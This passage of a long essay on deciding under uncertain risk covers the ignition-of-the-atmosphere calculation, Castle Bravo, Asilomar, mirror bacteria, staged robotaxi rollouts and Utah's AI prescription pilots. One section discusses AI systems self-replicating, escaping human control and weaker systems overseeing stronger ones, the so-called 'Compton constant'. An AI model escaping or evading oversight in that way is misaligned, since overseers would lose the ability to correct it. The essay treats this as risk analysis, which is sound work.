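An MeV is a million electronvolts, and burning a molecule of fuel releases only a few electronvolts. Nitrogen nuclei rarely fuse because their positive charges repel each other strongly. Nobody had measured how often they would fuse in a hot gas, so the report adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever there was doubt. It assumed that any two nuclei that hit each other hard enough would fuse and release the full 17.7 MeV.

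The main loss is through radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. The electrons swerve as they fly past nuclei, and in doing so they emit X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they leave without heating it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain.

The factor is the ratio of energy losses to energy gains, and the fire goes out as long as this ratio is above 1. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

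The margin of 1.6 applies only to air at that temperature, where the fire could have sustained itself if the physicists had underestimated fusion by 60 per cent. In a public article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, some 100,000 times cooler than the air in that calculation.

The bomb would also have to heat a lot of air at once. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres before they stop, so they would escape from a smaller ball of hot air with their energy. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* (2026), which explains the report's physics, calculates that Trinity fell short of heating such a ball by a factor of about 100 million. In a ball that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy, and the air would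 cool as it expanded.

Even so, on the report's last page the three physicists allowed for a distant chance that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. They added that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and its lack of good experimental support "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

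Bethe's article offered a partly separate argument based on the stars. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, far hotter than air near a bomb, and contains the same elements. Yet even the faster reactions there take millions of years to use up their fuel, at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion. Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small ball of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once. Bethe admitted that physicists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars also came partly from theory, so he treated this argument only as supporting evidence. He also wanted a new calculation before the test of any improved bomb.

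Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo, from first principles, the calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the air. The group reached essentially the same conclusion. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, without telling its experimenters why. The nuclei fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1975, after a radiation physicist revived the fear, the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a bomb of 375 megatons (million tons of TNT), again with an exaggerated fusion rate. Batzel (1975) reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that the reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy, and he called ignition of the air or the sea "completely impossible".

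### Compton's three in a million

In a well-known story, Compton set a numerical limit on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower.

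There are good reasons to doubt this. Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's quotations in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. The 1946 report also gives no probability, only a ratio of energy rates. Turning a safety factor of 1.6 into a chance of disaster would require estimating how likely the physicists were to be wrong, and by how much.

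The number has also changed as people have repeated it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, while a 2025 paper on AI gives it as three in 100,000, about ninety times as high.

Whatever Compton said, a limit of three in a million is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size of killing everyone means about 6,900 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

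### Castle Bravo and the reaction nobody counted

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the planned yield at 6 megatons and the actual yield at 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Other accounts give forecasts ranging from 5 to 7 megatons.

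The error was in the fuel, a lithium compound. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew would react. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to do nothing. But the fast neutrons in a hydrogen bomb can break lithium-7 apart:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The ³H is tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, and the neutron is released again and causes further reactions. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the supposedly inert lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

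Ord compares this with the ignition calculation. The Bravo designers came from the same laboratory, had worked on their problem for longer and knew more about fusion, but they were still wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size in the fusion rate would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. Ord argues that before anyone risks the whole world, the chance of a major error in the calculation should be under 1 per cent, and he doubts that the Manhattan Project could have promised that.

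The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier calculation. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they could err in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger and needed only to show that it stayed below a limit. The figure of 1.6 also applied only at a temperature no bomb could reach. But exaggerating every known danger does not protect against a reaction missing from the list, and a missing reaction caused the error at Bravo.

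### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and two co-authors had set out the general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose that an argument gives a probability *p* of disaster. Let *e* be the chance that the argument is flawed, and *q* the chance of disaster if it is. The total probability is then

*P* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*.

Suppose the physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, their calculation has a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously flawed, and disaster would follow in 1 of every 1,000 of those cases. The second term is then 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 10 in a million. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk and more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Reducing *p* further would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of error.

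A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so *q* may be small. Bethe's comparison with stars helped lower *q*, because it would still have been good evidence if the calculation of X-ray losses had contained a mistake. Checking reduces *e*. If outside reviewers would catch nine in ten flaws, *e* in this example falls to 1 in 1,000 and the total to about one in a million, below the limit.

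Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and Ord adds that scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb might have been too easily satisfied. He suggests that the project could have had a second team work on the problem without seeing the first team's answer, and told another group to make the strongest case against going ahead. Both steps would have taken few resources and could have been carried out without telling anyone outside the project. Ord also questions whether a handful of scientists from one nation had any right to decide for everyone else.

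### The case applied to AI

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the ignition report with OpenAI's technical report on its 2023 model GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but said that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this eerily similar to the last sentence of the ignition report, and notes that in both cases the people in charge went ahead anyway.

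Häggström gets the chronology wrong by treating the 1946 report as available to the project before Trinity. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects more broadly to such comparisons. It responds to an OpenAI researcher who wrote that the Manhattan Project tested the bomb while thinking it might ignite the atmosphere. The article argues that calculations had refuted Teller's theory well before the test, so the physicists weren't gambling with the world. This seems mostly right, but it makes the comparison less flattering to AI developers. The physicists could name the one process they feared, specify the conditions it required, and show that those conditions were out of reach by several orders of magnitude, but nobody can do this for the loss of control over an AI system.

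The physicist Max Tegmark would like AI companies to try to calculate the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this probability the "Compton constant". The name comes from the original Compton story, which the paper calls apocryphal. The paper also points out that the risk recurs with every new system. If the probability of losing control were 1 per cent each time, the chance of keeping control through 100 systems would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Tegmark has put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 per cent, according to a news report quoted in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025).

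Asking for a number forces developers to state their assumptions, which outsiders can then attack. But the number itself would deserve much less trust than the physicists' result. It would come from a simplified model of how weaker systems supervise stronger ones, with no equivalent of the measured nuclear forces or the stars to check it against. In the formula above, *e* would be large, and a reassuringly small *p* would mean very little. (Attempts to say how much AI risk is acceptable face the same difficulty.)

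### Recombinant DNA: a pause, then graded containment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread from person to person, and Berg put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy it. Their method for making this recombinant DNA was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

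Nobody had a theory that could settle the question the way the energy balance had settled Teller's. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

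In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to restart the research. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pressed for a second safeguard, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

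The US National Institutes of Health turned this into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed cabinets and airlocks like those used for the deadliest germs (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive in the wild. DNA from species closer to humans needed stricter precautions because it was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. Monkey DNA, for example, required either P4 with middle-level bacteria or P3 with the weakest bacteria.

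This resembles staged deployment, but it began with the safest settings and relaxed them as evidence came in. The evidence was mostly reassuring. British researchers had volunteers swallow the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which disappeared from the gut within days. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to enable this strain to cause an epidemic. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes are interrupted by sequences that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria generally can't use the genes as they stand.

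Researchers also tested the original fear directly. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* under P4 conditions. Mice that were fed or injected with the bacteria did not become infected. The government relaxed the rules from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Nothing went wrong afterwards in laboratories without special containment. This is better evidence of safety than the absence of harm under the strict rules, when containment might have prevented it.

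### What the pause cost, and what Asilomar left out

The full pause lasted about seven months, and the strictest rules about three years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and complained that the rules had held back research on cancer viruses for no good reason. In 1978 the rules forced a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene to take its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because it had no P4 laboratory of its own. The team returned with a rat gene by mistake. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover, and succeeded that year.

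American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982. Even if the rules delayed it by a year or two, diabetics had insulin from pigs and cows in the meantime, so the delay probably caused few deaths. Withdrawing RotaShield, which had no substitute, led to a far greater loss. The pause may also have prevented harsher laws. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976, and Congress considered several bills to regulate the field but passed none. Supporters of Asilomar credit the scientists' restraint for the bills' failure, although the reassuring evidence was also arriving by then.

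Critics object mainly to the agenda. The organisers kept to laboratory accidents and deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Yet in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make weapons. Participants also said little about releasing modified organisms on purpose. When a company wanted to spray altered bacteria on strawberry plants to protect them from frost, lawsuits and local opposition delayed the trial until 1987.

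Another complaint is that the researchers who wanted to do the experiments also defined the danger. Senator Edward Kennedy remarked in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. Asilomar's narrow agenda probably helped participants reach agreement in four days, but it left for later the question of whether anyone should alter human embryos. Experts were the right people to judge whether *E. coli* could spread, but they had no special authority on that question.

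### How often are warnings false?

If recombinant DNA was a false alarm, it matters how common false alarms are. In a chapter of the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They found that only four were: an expected swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. In most of the others, the danger was real, the science was still unsettled, or no regulator had acted on the warning.

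Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5 per cent, but that rate can't be applied to all warnings, because the cases came from critics' lists rather than a fair sample. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence had cleared the suspected hazard. Their count therefore leaves out warnings that people rightly ignored. It also leaves out unsettled cases, some of which may be false alarms that nobody can prove, since a clean record cannot show that a risk is zero. And if fear stops a technology before anyone uses it, the evidence that would clear it may never exist. The review does show that many of the best-known examples of needless caution are poor ones.

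Some false alarms also do far more harm than others. The saccharin scare, which began with bladder tumours in rats, led mostly to a warning label that American packets carried until 2000. The swine flu scare led the US government to vaccinate about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 450 in all.

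### Mirror bacteria

Biologists now face a proposal to create mirror bacteria, and many of them think Asilomar's answer, careful containment, would not be enough. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Nobody can make one yet, and researchers who have studied the problem think it would take at least another decade.

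In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned against creating mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and some immune defences depend on cutting up bacterial proteins, which would be difficult with mirror proteins. The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror cells, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest them. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

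The main reason for doubt is that mirror bacteria could not use most of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on, so they might starve. The group replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left or right form, and that engineers could add the ability to use others. A strain that made its own food from sunlight would depend even less on nutrients around it. Nobody has shown that a mirror bacterium could grow in an animal, and there may be an obstacle that biologists have missed, as there was with animal genes in *E. coli*. But Martin and Rowe could test the earlier fear on mice with bacteria that were easy to kill and that natural defences could handle, whereas the equivalent test here would require making a mirror bacterium. Researchers can learn something from mirror proteins and other molecules that cannot reproduce, and the group encouraged such studies.

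Never running the first trial would also give up much less here than it would have with recombinant DNA. Most of the benefits people expect from mirror biology come from single molecules, such as drugs that last longer because the body's enzymes cannot break them down, and chemists can make many of these molecules without living cells.

The harder disagreement is over where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of the cell that assembles proteins, would let chemists make long mirror proteins far more easily than they can now. It would also be one of the most important parts still needed to build a mirror bacterium. Some researchers want to stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, while others think this would sacrifice useful chemistry to prevent a danger still many steps away.

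## Driverless taxis and an AI prescriber: deployment in stages

The first trial of a mirror bacterium might be a disaster, whereas a driverless car that makes a mistake can kill only a few people, and the police, insurers and the press will probably notice. Staged deployment ought to work well for driverless cars, because each stage exposes few people and the harms are easy to count. Even so, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needed about fifteen years to collect enough miles for a convincing comparison with human drivers, and some of its cars' failures appeared only when it moved to a new kind of road.

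### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no more dangerous than that. The rule of three gives the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence:

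3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

A record without deaths is also the easiest case. Suppose the cars do sometimes kill people and somebody wants to know the death rate to within 20 per cent. The random error in a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*, so the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the total. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives *x* ≈ 96. At the death rate of human drivers, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

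Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars injure people at a lower rate than human drivers do. But real cars will not have perfect records, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish their safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

### Whether to wait for better cars

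If nobody can prove driverless cars safe in advance, regulators have to decide how safe they should seem before release. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modelled three policies: allowing the cars once they cause 10 per cent fewer deaths per mile than the average human driver, or waiting until they cause 75 or 90 per cent fewer. For RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars are introduced, how people adopt them and how they improve.

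Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the finding that introducing the vehicles early saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over the long term in every combination explored. Over 30 years the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

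RAND's model assumes that driverless cars improve faster once they are in use, and a simplified version shows that this assumption matters most. Suppose human drivers cause 35,000 deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 350 lives a year, and cars that are 90 per cent safer would save 3,150. If the better cars arrive in ten years whatever happens, releasing the 10 per cent safer cars now saves 3,500 lives in the meantime. If experience on the road brings the better cars forward by three years, it saves another 8,400, so most of the benefit in this example comes from learning by doing.

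But if a few notorious crashes led governments to keep driverless cars off the road for two years just as better ones became available, the ban would lead to 6,300 deaths, more than early release had prevented. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless-car safety, objects to relying on an average at all. Cars could be 10 per cent safer overall and still kill more pedestrians, or kill people through mistakes that would count as reckless in a human driver.

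RAND's own earlier study implies a more basic difficulty, that nobody could tell before release whether a car was 10 per cent safer than a human driver. Measuring a death rate to within 10 per cent takes about 384 deaths, which would mean some 35 billion miles of driving at the human rate. A regulator who tried to follow the early policy could easily approve cars that were slightly worse than people. The model is persuasive about the harm of demanding perfection, but it does little to help regulators recognise when a car has met the lower standard.

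### From safety drivers to freeways

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. For years its cars carried trained drivers who could take over, and engineers studied each takeover to work out what the car would have done by itself. The company began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2018, usually with a specialist still at the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. In each city it started in a limited area and later enlarged it.

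California made some of these steps compulsory. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and another agency decides whether a company may charge for rides. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to ordinary passengers until November 2025, and a year later freeways were part of the service in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

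### What 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes on city streets, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82 per cent fewer |
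| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95 per cent fewer |

Over the whole distance, human drivers would have been in about 1,020 crashes with injuries, while Waymo's cars were in about 180. Nearly half of those 180 were front-to-rear collisions, the type in which Waymo's advantage was smallest.

The human baseline starts from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. Location makes a large difference, as the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in the San Francisco baseline and 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because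 the federal road safety agency estimates that people fail to report 32 per cent of them to the police.

That last adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Other differences are harder to remove. The baseline doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The baseline also includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo is being compared with the drivers now on the road. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, though a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard.

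Waymo has an interest in showing that its cars are safe, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal rules require, publishes the data for others to check, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but Waymo did 4 per cent worse than human drivers in Austin, where there was little data.

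Two analyses by different people agree closely on injuries, so the benefit on city streets is almost certainly real and much larger than the 10 per cent in RAND's early policy. But IIHS also warned that the reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo chose to disclose.

There is much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would occur in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. That distance is slightly below RAND's 275 million, which assumes no deaths. In January 2025, however, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. Waymo was not to blame, but the human statistics also include blameless vehicles, so the death belongs in the comparison. Counting even one death raises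 the miles needed to about 435 million. These figures are rough, since the national rate covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles as well as city streets.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. It points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Better evidence comes from real roads, where Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes and human drivers would have had 58, a 95 per cent reduction. This makes a lower death rate likely, though nobody has measured one yet.

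The total also mixes many versions of the software, because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which endangers the people near one car, a faulty update can change thousands of cars overnight. The earlier safety record would then be a poor guide to how safely the cars drive after the update.

### The closed lanes

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its cars had driven too little on them to compare, and the next problem appeared there. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane. Waymo told federal regulators that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or had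 failed to recognise the construction zones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 cars. It was the company's second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). A recall of this kind usually means a formal notice and a software update, and the cars stay where they are.

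The problem came back in the autumn. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. The next day, another car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The DMV's spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", including to construction workers, and that earlier restrictions and corrections had not prevented a recurrence.

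The following week Waymo stopped freeway rides throughout the country, and on 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one recall concerned police officers' hand signals at junctions, and that Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which the company was still looking for a remedy. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo could meanwhile keep testing on freeways outside California with trained specialists, which would be a return to an earlier stage of deployment.

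Nobody was hurt in the eleven autumn incidents, so counting injuries would not have exposed the problem. Eleven incidents are also too few to show that the risk of injury was low. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 24 per cent chance of injuring somebody, there would be a 5 per cent chance of eleven entries without an injury, since (1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05. This calculation treats the incidents as independent, which they were not, since several cars running the same software made the same mistake at the same closure. The DMV was right to act on the near misses instead of waiting for a car to hit a worker.

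By the pilot formula, containment was good. Waymo and the DMV could withdraw the cars from freeways within days, city service continued, and passengers lost little except time. Correction went much less well, because Waymo returned its cars to the freeways with an inadequate fix. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A corrected system needs its own trial, because the earlier incident-free miles were driven by a different version.

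### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through the same stages in San Francisco at nearly the same time. In August 2023 California let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

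Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The department later said that the video they showed ended at the first stop and that nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play all of it but had probably had internet trouble, and that they had chosen to rely on the video instead of describing what happened.

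On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The company stopped driverless service nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars in November to change their software. Its chief executive resigned the same month. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

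Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, because dragging an injured person is a serious failure. But it had a software fix within about five weeks, and regulators could have restricted its service while it tested one, as they later did with Waymo on freeways. Once regulators doubted what Cruise told them, they could no longer rely on its account of the next incident. A pilot is useful for detecting harm only if the people who decide whether to continue it learn of the harm, and Cruise held most of the evidence.

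IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars between 2021 and 2024. It had no mileage for the cars, so it could not calculate their crash rate or tell whether they were more or less dangerous than Waymo's cars or human drivers.

### Utah's AI prescriber

An AI system that prescribes medicine also starts with a human in charge, but its mistakes are harder to see than a crash. In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health, a private company, use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Doctors then review decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied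 to the skin.

Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets up a twelve-month test of the service. It bars Nolla from implying that Utah endorses its product and from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

The stages resemble the phases of a drug trial, but the numbers are small. The rule of three gives the most that a clean record could rule out:

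| Stage completed | Prescriptions reviewed | Highest harm rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3 per cent |
| Review afterwards | 500 in all | 0.6 per cent |
| A year of weekly samples, if each had 20 cases | about 1,500 in all | 0.2 per cent |

After 500 clean cases, the AI could still be harming 6 patients in every 1,000. A much higher harm rate could go unnoticed in a small group. If 1 patient in 20 has very dark skin, on which inflammation can look different in photographs, the first 500 cases include only about 25 such patients, too few to rule out a harm rate of 11 per cent in that group.

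The weekly sample is useful mainly for detecting a change. Suppose an update made 1 prescription in 50 harmful. A sample of 20 would include at least one harmful prescription about a third of the time, so doctors would typically need around three weeks to find the first, and the AI would keep issuing them in the meantime.

All these figures assume that a reviewing doctor recognises a harmful prescription. The doctor can check whether the AI chose a suitable cream for the condition the patient reported, but several harms would not be visible at that point:

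- A severe allergic reaction might affect one patient in many thousands, and it would happen after the review.
- A patient might become pregnant while using a retinoid, a common type of acne treatment that doctors usually tell pregnant women to avoid.
- Acne can be a sign of a hormonal disorder, which a doctor might notice in a consultation but which the AI might never ask about.
- Wide use of antibiotic creams can breed resistant bacteria. As with CFCs, that harm depends on total use and extends to people who never took part.

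Counting cases instead of weeks adds to the problem, because acne treatments usually take at least six weeks to work. If 100 people a day signed up, the pilot would reach its 500th patient in five days, before anyone knew whether the first patient's skin had improved. A better rule would require both a minimum number of cases and enough time to follow them up.

Utah already had some experience from an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which could rule out a harm rate above about 1.2 per cent in that class. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*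 (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The department said the AI would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first results. Over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The other 9 per cent may or may not have been dangerous, and two doctors would also disagree sometimes. Without knowing how often doctors disagree with each other, it is difficult to say whether the AI did worse than a doctor. Waymo's researchers could compare its cars with millions of human drivers, but nobody keeps an equivalent record of doctors' prescribing mistakes. The doctors who reviewed the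 AI's recommendations also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewing a prescription is riskier than it looks, because the prescriber has to notice new side effects, overdue laboratory tests and interactions with other drugs. Many of these problems arise after the last prescription, so an AI that relies on the patient's answers could miss them, as could a doctor who reads only the resulting record.

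For acne creams, a small and imperfect pilot is still reasonable. Most mistakes would cause irritation that ends when the patient stops using the cream, and patients get cheap treatment without waiting for an appointment. Delaying the pilot would also matter much less than delaying driverless cars, since acne rarely does serious harm. Nolla's 500 cases would be weak evidence for letting an AI start patients on stronger medicines, where a single wrong choice could kill. The current agreement does not allow that, and Nolla would need the state's written approval to go beyond what it proposed.

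## The GPT-4o update: a harm the tests did not measure

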